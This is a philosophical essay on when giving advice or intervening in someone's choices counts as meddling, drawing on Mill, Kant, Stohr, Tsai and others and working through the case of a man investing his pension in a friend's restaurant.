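Mill holds that nobody may punish a man for rashness that harms only himself, but he says it would be a great misunderstanding to take this for indifference. He thinks people owe one another help in telling better from worse. They may offer a man advice and encouragement, and even "obtrude" them on him, as long as he makes the final decision. Mill regrets that good manners stop people from honestly pointing out each other's faults.

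He has two main reasons for leaving the decision to the man himself. The man has far more at stake in his own life than almost anyone else, and he knows his feelings and circumstances better than an outsider could. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, such as that a man of sixty wants security, which may be false or may not fit him. These are good reasons not to overrule him, but weaker reasons for saying nothing, because he can use what he knows about himself to sort good advice from bad.

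Blaming someone is different from advising him. Mill discusses a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family. The man deserves blame for failing his family, not for being extravagant, and he would deserve just as much blame if he had put the money they needed into the most prudent investment. So the neighbour's warning about the restaurant can be justified even if his charge of selfishness isn't.

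### When advice becomes pressure

Radzik thinks Mill is too relaxed about persuasion. She quotes Ferdinand Schoeman's warning that only a fine line separates it from intimidation and harassment, particularly when many people share the persuader's opinion. Advice can feel hostile even when the adviser means it kindly, and just knowing that other people are watching and judging can be painful. Radzik thinks the limits on giving advice, which Mill seems to regard as unfortunate rules of politeness, protect the individuality and self-development that he defends in the rest of the book.

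Mill's own remarks show how advice can turn into pressure. He thinks people can't help looking down on someone who behaves like a fool, so warning him of this beforehand does him a service. But if the neighbour adds that warning to his advice about restaurants, he tells the man that he will think less of him for going ahead. The man can shrug this off once, but if he hears it from everyone he knows, he may drop the plan to keep their respect without agreeing with them.

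Mill seems to be right about single remarks, and Radzik about campaigns. A neighbour who mentions the two closures once gives the man something to think about. If the neighbour brings them up every time they meet, he is only pressuring the man, because he is no longer telling him anything new.

### An invitation to trust

Advisers don't always give their reasons. Suppose the accountant hears the plan and says only, "I wouldn't." If the man trusts her, he might sensibly give up the idea without seeing any figures. It is a little puzzling how her words could give him a reason to do so, since she has not given him an order or offered him anything.

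Edward Hinchman argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that to tell people something is to invite them to trust the speaker, and a companion paper extends the idea to advice. On this view, the accountant's advice gives the man a reason if trusting her is reasonable. Threats and flattery can also change what people do, but they rely on what the hearer happens to want or fear. A person who takes advice uses his judgement, although he judges the adviser rather than an argument.

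Advice needs less standing than urging, partly because an adviser makes an offer that the hearer may decline. A man being advised about restaurants mainly needs to know whether his adviser understands them and means him well, and he can work that out without asking what business it is of hers.

But invitations can be presumptuous too. It would be odd to invite someone on holiday an hour after meeting them, and awkward for them to refuse. Likewise, if the neighbour says "Trust me, don't do it", the man must either follow his advice or show that he doesn't trust him. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, starts instead from the idea that advice exists because people who are working out what to do need to pool their resources. If advising is a way of thinking together, an uninvited adviser has joined in before the other person agreed to it.

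### Peter's statistics

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that a person can be treated paternalistically merely by being given good reasons, which philosophers often assume is impossible. His main example is Peter, whose daughter Claire has offers from several law schools and doctoral programmes in philosophy. Peter wants her to choose law. He doubts that she will consider everything she should, and he isn't open to her changing his mind. Although she has another month to decide, he presents her that same evening with income statistics, job placement data, labour market forecasts and accounts of how each profession treats women. He doesn't hide what he wants her to do.

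All of this information may be accurate and useful, but Tsai thinks Claire can still object to the way her father has treated her. On his account, giving someone reasons is paternalistic if it meets three conditions together:

- **Distrust:** Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence about her own good.
- **Conveying it:** he lets her see this distrust, here by not waiting to find out what she would discover for herself.
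- **Intrusion:** he breaks in on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently.

Claire might have found the same statistics a week later. Now, whatever she chooses, she will be deciding for or against her father's case.

By this test, the neighbour wasn't being paternalistic when he mentioned the closures, because he thought the man simply hadn't heard about them, not that he was bad at weighing evidence. The sister would be more like Peter if she brought her brother a folder of restaurant accounts and pension tables on the same evening she heard about his plan. Since he is sixty, he might be even more insulted than Claire was.

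Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, describe similar cases as ones in which the persuader lacks standing to persuade. In their example, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has a strong opinion and arguments that Bertha would find convincing but hasn't asked for. If Alice speaks up at once, she pushes Bertha into thinking about the question before she wants to, and suggests that Bertha couldn't answer it alone. If Alice waits until Bertha has made an appointment or told her partner that they are going to be parents, she implies that Bertha got it wrong. Mitchell and Douglas think this is even more disrespectful. It may also leave Bertha doubting her ability to make important decisions.

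In one respect, it is worse if Alice's arguments are convincing. Because she hardly knows Bertha, Alice could talk her into a choice that doesn't suit Bertha's own values and that Bertha would have rejected after thinking it through herself. Mitchell and Douglas allow that a close friend might properly say more, and that Alice would do better to only make suggestions and make clear that the choice is Bertha's.

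Whether advice comes too late surely depends on what the adviser has to offer. Alice can offer only her opinion about a choice Bertha has already made. But if the man had promised his friend the money and not yet signed the transfer form, he would probably still want to hear about the closures.

### What Claire could complain about

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but disagrees about why. Davis reads Tsai as saying that it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against her will.

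The two explanations give different results if we change the example. Suppose Claire likes to hear her father's opinion before she forms her own, and is glad of the statistics. She has lost some independence, but Peter has done nothing she didn't want. Or suppose she told him last week that she didn't want to discuss the decision. Then he is acting against her will even if she throws the statistics away and decides by herself.

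Davis's explanation seems better in both versions. It also fits how people talk about meddling, since someone who says "mind your own business" doesn't have to show that the advice has made her life worse. But it is less helpful to an adviser who doesn't know what the other person wants. The man with the pension savings has never said whether he would welcome advice. He might also refuse it for a bad reason, perhaps because he half suspects that the plan is foolish and doesn't want anyone to confirm it.

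Other critics think Peter's case is a poor example. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that it falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, criticises Tsai's three conditions in more detail. Anyone who tries to persuade someone must think that person may have missed something, or there would be no point in speaking. A little distrust is therefore unavoidable and harmless. Peter could have supposed only that Claire had overlooked a particular article, told her that the decision was hers, and listened to her reasons as well as giving his own. All three conditions would still have held to a slight degree, but few people would find that conversation disrespectful.

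This is a fair criticism of the conditions, but it doesn't excuse Peter. If his evening of statistics doesn't count as ideal persuasion, Claire still has the same complaint about it. Much family advice is also closer to what Peter did than to the ideal, because people seldom advise a relative while seriously wondering whether the relative is right. Even good persuasion isn't always permissible. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, argues that a method may be likely to change someone's mind rationally and still be one we ought not to use.

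Galley describes a common version of Peter's fault. A speaker gives his reasons and expects the hearer to understand them, but tells her to stop arguing and just think about what he has said. She can still reason, but Galley thinks he has failed to return respect because he wants her to consider his reasons and won't consider hers.

Even an open-minded persuader can find it hard to avoid giving offence. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, observes that people often hold on to political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to family and friends, while taking pride in having reasoned well about those beliefs. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive. If he brings them up, he is uncivil, because he suggests that the other person hasn't reasoned as well as she thinks. If he uses them to persuade her without mentioning them,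 he is manipulating her. Marshall thinks that trying to persuade her can still be right, but that she may reasonably resent it.

Perhaps the man believes in the restaurant because his friend does, or because he dreads having nothing to do when he retires. The accountant would be insensitive if she talked only about profit margins. His sister might be right if she told him he was just lonely, but he would probably be furious.

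### Giving up on someone

Galley argues that keeping quiet can be just as disrespectful as speaking up. In one example, David, a professor, stops for coffee on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation. His waitress, Rebecca, is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has had the science falsified. David could give her the evidence he is about to present in his lecture, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing.

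Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically. He distrusts her ability to engage with his reasons, so he manages her instead of trying to persuade her, and he assumes he is the better judge of what she can understand. Galley thinks David should instead attribute her belief to a specific error, such as relying on bad sources. More generally, Galley holds that people have a duty not to let this kind of distrust stop them from trying to persuade others, though other considerations can outweigh it.

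"Paternalistic" is an odd word for David's silence, since he isn't acting for Rebecca's good. Galley follows the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks a person can be paternalistic without caring about the other's welfare, if he substitutes his judgement for hers on something properly under her control. It might be simpler to call David contemptuous. The example concerns a child's health as well as Rebecca's own choices.

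Galley's example of Tim, who drinks too much, is closer to the pension savings. If Tim's family confront him together, they show that they don't trust him to look after himself, but do trust him to recognise the problem once they have explained it. If they decide not to bother because they think he would never understand, they don't trust him to do either. Tim could well be more hurt to learn that his family had given up on him than that they had planned to confront him.

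Galley doesn't think that people must advise everyone they disagree with. David may keep quiet if he is tired or in a hurry, because his silence then has nothing to do with distrust. He could also have kept quiet because a waitress can't easily walk away from a customer who wants to lecture her. The neighbour insults the man if he says nothing about the restaurant because he has decided that the man is too stupid to listen, but not if he keeps quiet out of respect for the man's privacy.

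Friends have less freedom to stay silent. Duncan (2025) notes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that people often expect their friends to give advice and tell them hard truths. If the man loses his savings and then learns that his sister saw it coming, he may not be satisfied to hear that she didn't want to interfere.

### Helping people on their own terms

*Minding Others' Business* (Stohr 2009) quotes a passage in which Kant says that people should come closer to one another out of love but keep their distance out of respect. Someone who sees a stranger crying in public and wonders whether to go over may feel this conflict.

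Even when I act out of love, Kant says, I can benefit someone only according to that person's idea of happiness, not mine, unless the person is a young child or insane. Helping people means taking up ends they have set for themselves, though I need not take up all of them and should not take up any that are morally impermissible. Stohr gives the example of a friend who offers to help paint a house but thinks the owner's colour is ugly and uses another, which is worse than not offering at all.

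This rule allows much advice. Suppose a woman longs to spend a year in Africa and is about to accept a job in Suriname, which is in South America. Her friend helps her get what she wants by pointing out the mistake, provided he does it politely. The neighbour's news about the closures may help the man in the same way. If he is investing in the restaurant to have more money in old age, he will want to know that it is likely to fail.

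But the man may instead want to build something with his friend before he is too old, and think that doing so would be worth losing the money. The closures would still interest him, but they would not show that he was making a mistake. An adviser who kept insisting on security would be like the friend with the wrong paint. So the sister should probably find out what her brother hopes to get from his plan before she argues with him about it.

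Kant is less clear about advice on what to want. He says that pointing out a friend's faults is a duty of love, but adds that the friend will take this as a lack of respect and be offended that someone has been watching him and secretly criticising him. As Stohr notes, Kant doesn't say whether one should speak up anyway.

### Mrs Elton and the friend who drinks

Stohr thinks this gap is serious, because people sometimes want things that will ruin their lives. She begins with a mild case from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Jane Fairfax is a well-bred young woman without money who expects she will have to become a governess. Mrs Elton, a self-important newcomer, starts looking for a good position for her. Jane asks her to stop, but Mrs Elton carries on because she thinks Jane doesn't understand how much a good position matters.

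Kant's rule explains why this is disrespectful, since Mrs Elton puts her own idea of Jane's happiness in place of Jane's. But Stohr points out that Mrs Elton is partly right. Jane thinks a governess's life is so grim that it hardly matters which family she works for, yet Mrs Weston, Emma's former governess, is very happy. Jane has misjudged what kind of life could be good for her, whereas the woman bound for Suriname was mistaken about how to get what she wanted. Someone wise and kind, such as Mrs Weston, ought to talk to Jane about it, but it isn't clear that Kant could count this as helping.

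Stohr's second case is more urgent. A friend has just had surgery, and alcohol interacts dangerously with her medication. She keeps drinking even after seeing the medical evidence. Stohr considers pouring the drink away, ringing the friend's mother, who is good at making her feel guilty, and frightening her with true but carefully chosen stories of people who died. All of these go against what the friend wants, and some are manipulative. Yet Stohr thinks love sometimes requires pouring the drink away, especially if done openly.

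A defender of Kant could say that we should help people towards what they would want if they were fully rational. Stohr replies that this would excuse Mrs Elton, who could say that a rational Jane would want a good position. It is also hard to know what the rational version of a person would want. A drunk man will probably be grateful to the friend who takes his car keys, but perhaps not to the friend who stops him ringing his former girlfriend. If someone has been an addict for years, there may be no "normal" self whose wishes we could follow.

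### Sympathy and humility

Stohr's own solution comes from Aristotle's ethics. In place of love and respect, she puts two virtues, sympathy and humility. A sympathetic person cares whether someone's life goes well, not just whether they get what they want. To help wisely, she must know what is good for them, and this is where she needs humility. By humility Stohr means judging one's own abilities accurately and acting accordingly. A humble person has several questions to ask before she intervenes:

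- Does she know the whole story, and has she enough experience to understand it?
- Could her own faults be distorting her judgement? Someone who is too fond of comfort is a poor judge of whether a friend should take a job with a relief organisation overseas.
- Do other sensible people disagree with her? She should normally assume that her friend knows more about her own life than she does.
- Even if she is right, will stepping in make things better?

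Whether advice about a person's own good is meddling depends on the problem and on who is offering help. It is easy to see that a methamphetamine addiction will damage someone's life, but much harder to tell whether she has chosen the wrong career or husband. For Kant, every rational adult is owed the same respect, whereas Stohr thinks that some people are more justified in intervening than others. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mrs Elton hardly knows Jane Fairfax and is a snob without realising it. She also doesn't know that Jane is secretly engaged, which is partly why Jane keeps refusing her help.

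Stohr's account handles the case of the friend who drinks better than Kant's does. The danger is clear, the evidence is good and persuasion has failed, so humility gives little reason to hold back. It gives much more reason for caution in the restaurant case, because even the accountant, who can predict the losses better than anyone, doesn't know what the man would give up by keeping his money in the bank.

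But humility can't explain every charge of meddling. Even if the accountant knew everything about the man and judged perfectly what was good for him, he could still object if she kept advising him after he had asked her to stop. Humility is also little use to the people who most need it. Stohr admits that it is hard to know whether one is wise enough to intervene, and Mrs Elton is sure that she is. Kant's rule is easier for her to follow, because she can notice that Jane has said no without recognising that she herself is a snob.

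## Does a close relationship, or being asked, give standing?

Jane Fairfax hardly knew Mrs Elton and never asked for her help. Most readers would judge the interference more kindly if the two had been old friends, or if Jane had asked her to look for a position. Closeness and invitation are worth considering separately, because friends often step in unasked and people sometimes ask strangers for help.

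The philosopher David Enoch imagines that his wife hides the candy because he can't resist it. He says it would surely be much more objectionable for a distant colleague to do this, whatever one thinks of his wife doing it. Joseph Raz similarly holds that a person may object to a stranger who coerces him for his own good, even if the stranger has excellent reasons. According to *Contemporary Liberalism and Autonomy II* (2009), Raz dislikes coercion partly because it subjects one person to another's will. People who trust each other are less on guard against this, though they don't give up their independence entirely.

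### Why intimates might have more freedom

In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that the closer two adults are, the easier it is to justify one of them interfering with the other for the other's own good. In one of his examples, someone hides a friend's cigarettes. In another, a wife replaces the cardigan in her husband's suitcase with a blazer because he is leaving for a job interview. In a third, a woman doesn't tell her roommate that the roommate's abusive former boyfriend came to the door, because she fears the roommate will take him back.

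Tsai thinks closeness can reduce both the distrust and the intrusion that make paternalism offensive. If two people are raising children together and one drinks too much, the other has a reason to interfere that no outsider has, and the drinking is already partly her concern. Friends also let each other see weaknesses they hide from most people. A friend who acts on what she has seen is treating the other person as he has presented himself, so he may not feel insulted. The same act can also mean different things from different people, so a question about someone's health that might seem creepy from an acquaintance may cheer him up when a friend asks it.

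Friends also usually know more about each other, but Tsai doesn't rely on that alone, because a stranger could in principle learn the same facts.

He also recognises limits. Young adults can experience their parents' loving help as a threat to their independence. Friends may stop being equals if one is always the helper, though this matters less when they take turns depending on each other. Couples and friends develop their own understandings of how far each may intervene. The man with the pension savings has turned to his sister in trouble before, so he would hardly be shocked to learn that she worries about him. But they have never discussed money, and it is doubtful whether their understanding covers it.

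### Always less wrong, or generally less wrong

In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the common view that closeness makes paternalism less wrong. They define paternalism as interference that bypasses a person's judgement for her own good, and they discuss only autonomous adults. They take intimate relationships to be romances, close family ties and friendships in which people care about each other and neither is paid to look after the other.

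They distinguish two versions of the view. In the first, paternalism is always less wrong between intimates, so a single counterexample would refute it. In the second, paternalism is only generally less wrong between intimates, so refuting it requires comparing typical intimate cases, such as the hidden candy, with typical cases outside intimate life, such as seat belt laws.

Bengtson and Midtgaard attribute the "always" version to Tsai and Raz. If trust is part of every intimate relationship, and trust makes paternalism less wrong, then paternalism should be less wrong in every intimate relationship. The attribution is a little unfair to Tsai, who writes mostly about the difference closeness can make and allows in a note that a friend might have stronger reasons of respect to hold back. But Bengtson and Midtgaard argue against both versions.

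The simplest defence of the common view is that people have stronger duties to help those they are close to. Bengtson and Midtgaard reply that therapists and paramedics also have stronger duties to help than a passer-by does, without being close to the people they help. This does little to weaken the defence, because a sister and a paramedic could each have more freedom to step in than a stranger, for different reasons. They argue more convincingly that even a very strong duty to help doesn't show that going behind someone's back is an acceptable way to fulfil it, and that closeness may also strengthen duties that count against intervening. Enoch himself says that his wife may have a special obligation not to think ill of him, and many people would be more upset if their partner signed them up for a gym than if their doctor did.

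When people share a project, one may interfere with the other for her own sake, which isn't paternalistic. A parent might, for example, interfere with the other parent's drinking so that she won't be left with all the work. Bengtson and Midtgaard therefore use a different case. A couple share the project of clearing plastic from the places where turtles live. He drinks too much to do his part properly, so when his drinking companions leave a message inviting him out, she doesn't pass it on, partly for his own good. Bengtson and Midtgaard think that withholding the message would be equally wrong if she were only an acquaintance who knew just as much about him but had no part in the project. They may be right about how paternalistic it is, but the partner relies on him to turn up, and that gives her a complaint about his drinking which the acquaintance lacks.

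### The friend who intercepts a message

Bengtson and Midtgaard's most persuasive example concerns trust. A woman keeps falling for "bad boys" who break her heart, and she talks about this freely with a close friend. One day the friend intercepts a message from another of these men. The woman could well be furious. She is grateful for her friend's support, but she objects to her friend meddling in her love life, however messy it is. Trusting a friend may include trusting her not to do this sort of thing, in which case the interception is also a betrayal.

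The example also counts against the idea that paternalism is less insulting when it comes from a friend. The woman had admitted only to bad taste in men, but by intercepting the message, her friend implies that she can't run her own life.

What an act expresses depends on more than how close the two people are. If a man secretly arranges for his partner to work fewer hours because he fears she will burn out, he may seem to be saying that women should spend more time at home. Bengtson and Midtgaard think the act would be less insulting if a female stranger did it. But the stranger differs from the partner in sex as well as closeness. A male stranger who did the same would probably insult her at least as much as her partner does, so the example doesn't show that closeness makes no difference.

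Bengtson and Midtgaard challenge what may look like the intimate's clearest advantage, better knowledge. They argue that a stranger with a good enough algorithm could know as much, and that a therapist may know more. They also cite experiments in which people were less swayed by the fear of losses when they chose for someone else than when they chose for themselves. If distance helps people judge well, closeness could be a handicap. Friends may also need more evidence before they act, because they owe each other the benefit of the doubt and put a valuable relationship at risk. These points show that an intimate doesn't always know best, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that intimates usually know more than strangers, which is all the "generally" version requires.

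Bengtson and Midtgaard build the last argument themselves, from a distinction Enoch draws. A person can be autonomous in the sense that his life fits his deepest commitments, or in the sense that he has the final say. When Enoch's daughter refuses to pass him the salt for the sake of his health, she denies him the final say, but nothing he deeply cares about is at stake. Perhaps deep commitments matter most between intimates, so that a wife may overrule her husband's choice of pudding to protect his wish for a long life. Bengtson and Midtgaard see no reason to believe this, since friends often tell each other "that's my decision", as the woman with the intercepted message would.

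### Two faults or one

If the common view is false, it is puzzling that so many people believe it. Bengtson and Midtgaard suggest that people confuse closeness with three other things:

- **Consent:** we assume that Enoch agreed to his wife's interference, perhaps by marrying her. But marrying someone isn't agreeing to be managed, and if he did agree, it is the agreement that makes the difference.
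- **Joint projects:** partners may make each other do their share, but they do this for the sake of the project.
- **Coordination:** in a village where some people are prone to drink too much, it may work best if each drinker's partner is in charge of restraining them.

Tsai had already rejected consent as an explanation, using an example from David Owens. Owens describes taking the same bus home as a colleague until they become friends and owe each other things. Neither ever agreed to be friends, let alone to accept interference.

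The suggestion about coordination could explain where the partner's standing comes from, though Bengtson and Midtgaard don't draw this conclusion. If everyone in the village expects partners to deal with the drinking, it really is the partner's place to speak up, and a neighbour who does so is speaking out of turn.

Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, take a middle position. In their example, William, who is normally calm, is so angry with his supervisor that he is about to ring him and resign. His friend Sarah knows that he makes rash decisions when he feels slighted and later regrets them, so she takes the phone out of his hand. Baumann and Betzler think she may do this because William isn't thinking straight and has a good job to lose. Her permission doesn't depend on the friendship, but the friendship makes taking the phone something she ought to do. If William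 had calmly decided to confront his supervisor, taking the phone would be wrong, and worse because she is his friend. In less clear cases, friendship can make interfering either permissible or wrong. Habitual interference is especially bad for a friendship because the friend starts to look like a guardian.

On this view, a stranger at the next table who somehow knew everything Sarah knows could also take the phone. That is hard to accept, because William could ask the stranger why it was any of their business, but he could hardly ask Sarah that.

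Bengtson and Midtgaard ask only when paternalism is wrong. But the colleague who hides Enoch's candy is also meddling, while Enoch's wife, like the wife who pours away the whisky, is not. So even if they are right that her paternalism is no less wrong than the colleague's, the colleague would still have behaved worse. This seems to explain the candy case better than a confusion about consent does. It also fits the case of the friend who intercepts the message. She may be entitled to say what she thinks of the man, but discussing their love lives doesn't entitle her to decide which messages her friend receives.

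### When the friend only gives advice

Most of what friends do for each other does not bypass anyone's judgement. If the sister tells her brother that she thinks the restaurant will fail, he can still decide for himself. Unless she overwhelms him with reasons, as Tsai's Peter did to his daughter, Bengtson and Midtgaard's objections hardly apply to her, and her closeness to him can give her standing to intervene, as the common view holds.

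Duncan explains that caring about someone gives you standing only if your relationship makes it appropriate to care about that part of their life. If caring were enough, any kind-hearted stranger would have standing. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant recommends the steamed clams because the place is known for them. She is being friendly. If she recommends them because they are better for your cholesterol, you may wonder why she cares about your cholesterol. A close friend can say the same thing, and might even be at fault for not mentioning it. A tutor properly cares about her pupil's work, and about his self-esteem only as far as it affects his work, while the pupil's friend cares about how his life is going as a whole.

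On this account, friends may offer reasons about such matters but may not make demands. A spouse sometimes may make demands, because the couple's lives are so intertwined that neither can reach their shared goals without the other's cooperation. So the man's wife can tell him to leave his pension savings alone, while his sister can only give him reasons to.

A friend with standing can still do harm. Duncan describes Phelipé, who has recently resolved to put his studies first and is thinking of going to a party the night before a test. His friend Alex reminds him of all the times he stayed out too late, and says Phelipé will probably do it again. Duncan thinks this is Alex's business, and that giving reasons is a proper way to intervene. But Phelipé takes Alex's opinion of him seriously, so Alex's doubts matter more than a stranger's would. They may make Phelipé lose confidence in a resolution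 that he made precisely because of those earlier failures.

The sister can't claim standing just because she is the man's sister. Duncan doubts that being siblings in itself gives people particular duties of care to each other, though siblings often become friends as well. So it may matter more that the man has come to her in trouble than that they have the same parents.

### What an invitation does

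The man could remove all this uncertainty by asking his sister what she thinks. If he asked the accountant, whom he has never met, she could properly tell him things that his sister should keep to herself.

Inviting someone, like consenting, is an exercise of a normative power. Ruth Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, distinguishes such powers from other ways of giving people reasons. A boulder that falls onto a path gives walkers a reason to swerve, but nobody created that reason by exercising a power. Similarly, a man who bursts into tears on a park bench gives passers-by a reason to come over, but he hasn't invited them.

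Telech (2022), in *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, analyses an invitation as a directive that also gives permission and that the other person is free to decline. The person who invites hosts the activity, and presents herself as wanting the guest there and thinking the guest might like to come. Telech thinks the power to invite is valuable because it gives people some creative control over the relationships they cultivate. If advising is a way of thinking together, as Habgood-Coote suggests, then the man hosts the thinking about his pension and can choose whom to invite into it.

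When someone asks for advice, he also makes a request, which gives the other person a reason to help. *How Requests Create Reasons* illustrates this with a stranger who is lost in the subway. You might walk past him, telling yourself you will help the next lost person. Once he asks you for directions, you have to help him or have a reason not to. If the man asks the accountant about the restaurant, he removes an objection to her speaking and also makes it a little rude for her to say nothing.

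In a passage that Snedegar quotes, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says that consent and pledges can "both expand and contract" what is a person's business. If you agree that I may reproach you for something, I no longer meddle by doing so. If I promise to stay out of your relationship with your mother, I may have to keep quiet about a wrong I could otherwise have mentioned. So a person can lose standing without doing anything wrong. If the sister promised her brother never to bring up money again, she would have less standing on that subject than the neighbour, who has promised nothing.

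This power is limited, because people can invite comment only on matters that are theirs to share. The man can ask the accountant about his savings, but he can't entitle her to criticise how his wife spends hers. An invitation also doesn't make the adviser wise or kind, though it does rule out some replies. If the man asks his cousin what he thinks of the plan, he can hardly dismiss the answer on the ground that the cousin once did the same thing.

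### A letter and a marriage

People who ask for help seldom say exactly what their request covers. Suppose a woman asks a colleague to look over a draft letter to their employer. In it she requests a one-year transfer to another city and mentions that her husband will stay at home. The colleague corrects two sentences, then tells her that couples who live apart soon drift apart and that she should reconsider.

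She told him about her husband so that he could help with the letter. That didn't invite him to comment on her marriage, even though the letter discussed it. Similarly, letting a plumber through the bedroom to reach a pipe doesn't invite his opinion of the room. People constantly have to reveal things to get help, and they would find this much harder if everything they revealed were then open to comment.

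The colleague may do more than correct her grammar, because she wants a letter that works. If he thinks the sentence about her husband makes her sound undecided, he can advise her to leave it out, even though it is about her marriage. If he knows that the employer stopped granting such transfers last month, he should tell her, although she asked only about the wording. In both cases he is helping with what she is trying to do. When he tells her to stay with her husband, he is questioning whether she should do it at all, and she didn't ask him that.

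The answer depends on the details. If the letter proposed to her husband that they spend a year apart, the colleague could hardly help without discussing the marriage, though he would still do better to ask what she wanted to say than to tell her what to feel. If the letter showed that her husband was violent, the danger might justify the colleague in speaking up, regardless of what she had asked him to do. If the colleague were an old friend, he might already have standing to voice concern about her marriage. Asking him about the letter gives him permission to help with it and doesn't usually take away any permission he had before, though she could take it away by saying "just the spelling, please".

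When the colleague is unsure, he can ask whether she wants to talk about the move or only wants the letter checked. Even this question touches on her marriage, but she can easily decline to discuss the move.

### Ending an invitation

An invitation to advise someone normally lapses once it has served its purpose. After the woman has sent her letter, the colleague can't keep suggesting better phrases. If the man asks the accountant whether to invest and then signs the transfer form, she no longer has permission to tell him he was foolish, though he would probably want to hear about a way to get the money back. An invitation may also lapse when the relationship behind it ends. Duncan points out that a long history of exchanging advice doesn't give someone standing after a friendship is over.

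People can also withdraw an invitation early, and the person invited can decline it. *Kukla on Sexual Negotiation (II)* (2019) reports the philosopher Kukla's view that people have no right to feel aggrieved when someone turns down their invitation, but may feel aggrieved if the person accepts and then casually backs out. So the accountant may decline to look at the restaurant's books, but if she agrees and then doesn't bother, the man has a complaint if he was counting on her.

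It is different if the man changes his mind. Suppose she has spent an evening on the books, and after ten minutes he says he would rather not hear any more. She may fairly complain about the wasted evening, and he owes her thanks and perhaps a fee, but he doesn't have to keep listening. The decision was always his, and he would have little control over who took part in it if he couldn't withdraw an invitation.

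### Standing invitations and confidences

Some invitations to intervene have no fixed end. A man may tell a friend, "Always let me know when I'm being an idiot," and then tell her to mind her own business when she does. For advice, his later refusal should normally take priority, though she can fairly remind him once of what he said. If a refusal in the heat of the moment always cancelled the invitation at once, the invitation would be useless on the occasions he had in mind.

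More forceful interventions need a clearer invitation. Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine that the woman with the bad boyfriends once told her friend, "I wish you would stop me before I got too deep into such relationships." They think this would make an intervention considerably easier to justify, though other things about the friendship could still count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interference without the person's consent, so an intervention she had consented to wouldn't be paternalism. But her remark might cover a stern talking-to and not cover reading her messages, and she may have been expressing regret rather than giving permission.

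Tacit invitations are harder still, because people who confide in a friend usually want something from them, and it is easy to mistake what. The woman talked about her love life constantly, but she wanted someone to listen and support her. Someone who says "I don't know what to do about my pension" may be asking for advice, or only complaining. *Why Not Ask* observes that whether words count as a request, an invitation or the mere expression of a desire depends heavily on culture. It may also vary between families.

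People who want to give advice have an obvious motive to see an invitation where there is none. Mrs Elton, for example, would have taken almost anything Jane said as an invitation. It is safer to assume that a confidence permits only the mildest responses, such as sympathy and questions, until the person who confided shows that they want more. The sister can therefore treat her brother's past confidences as a reason to ask about the restaurant, but not as permission to ring his friend.

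### Doctors, coaches and sponsors

People who consult a doctor, train with a coach or choose a sponsor in an alcohol recovery group don't have to spell out what they are inviting, because both sides more or less know the terms of the role. A doctor may ask a patient with a sore knee how much he drinks. A coach may tell a runner to go to bed early and expect her to do it. A sponsor, who is a recovering alcoholic helping a newer member stay sober, may ring a man at midnight and ask bluntly whether he has been drinking, which even his brother might hesitate to do.

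This permission can allow a lot of interference, but only within a narrow area. A coach may send a runner to bed, but he has no say in whom she marries unless the marriage is ruining her training, and even then he should probably discuss the training rather than the marriage. Tsai describes a patient who consents to one treatment and refuses another. While he is under anaesthetic for the first, his doctor gives him the second because she thinks he has chosen badly. She is acting on a medical matter and for his good, but he never authorised her to choose for him. Her role gives her standing to recommend the second treatment, even firmly, but the final decision is his.

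Some roles give people standing to intervene uninvited. A paramedic can treat an unconscious stranger because society has given her that job and he can't be asked. A lifeguard can order a swimmer out of the water even if this annoys the swimmer. But these roles exist mainly for emergencies and shared places, and no one has the job of watching over other people's investments.

The accountant has all the training such a role would require, but the man isn't her client. If he were, she would fail him by saying nothing about the restaurant. As things are, she can't appeal to a relationship, a role or a request, only to her knowledge of how this is likely to end.

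## Does knowing better, or being affected, give standing?

The accountant knows more about restaurants than the man, his sister, the neighbour and the cousin combined, so she would have the best claim to speak up if knowledge gave people standing. If standing came from being affected, the sister's claim would be much better, because her brother will probably turn to her again if he loses his money.

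### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone authority over others. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. But he calls the tempting inference from better judgment to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund is writing about government, and by authority he means the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by commanding them.

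Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. This is why Tsai's doctor may not give her patient the treatment he refused, even if she is right that he needs it. Expertise isn't enough even in medicine, which looks like the best case for rule by experts because nobody would hold a vote on a life-and-death medical decision.

Similarly, Estlund assumes that, within limits, people must respect a jury's verdict in a criminal trial even when it is wrong, so someone who knows that an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him privately. But if trials were no better than chance at telling the guilty from the innocent, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect their verdicts. Good judgement can therefore be part of what gives someone authority without being enough on its own.

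In an exchange on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund asks what, added to expertise, would give someone authority. He prefers the principle that a claim to expertise supports political authority only if a wide range of people could accept it, including many who are mistaken but not the crazy or the vicious. He suspects that no group's claim to know better about politics would pass this test. A more obvious principle is that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could decide that for themselves.

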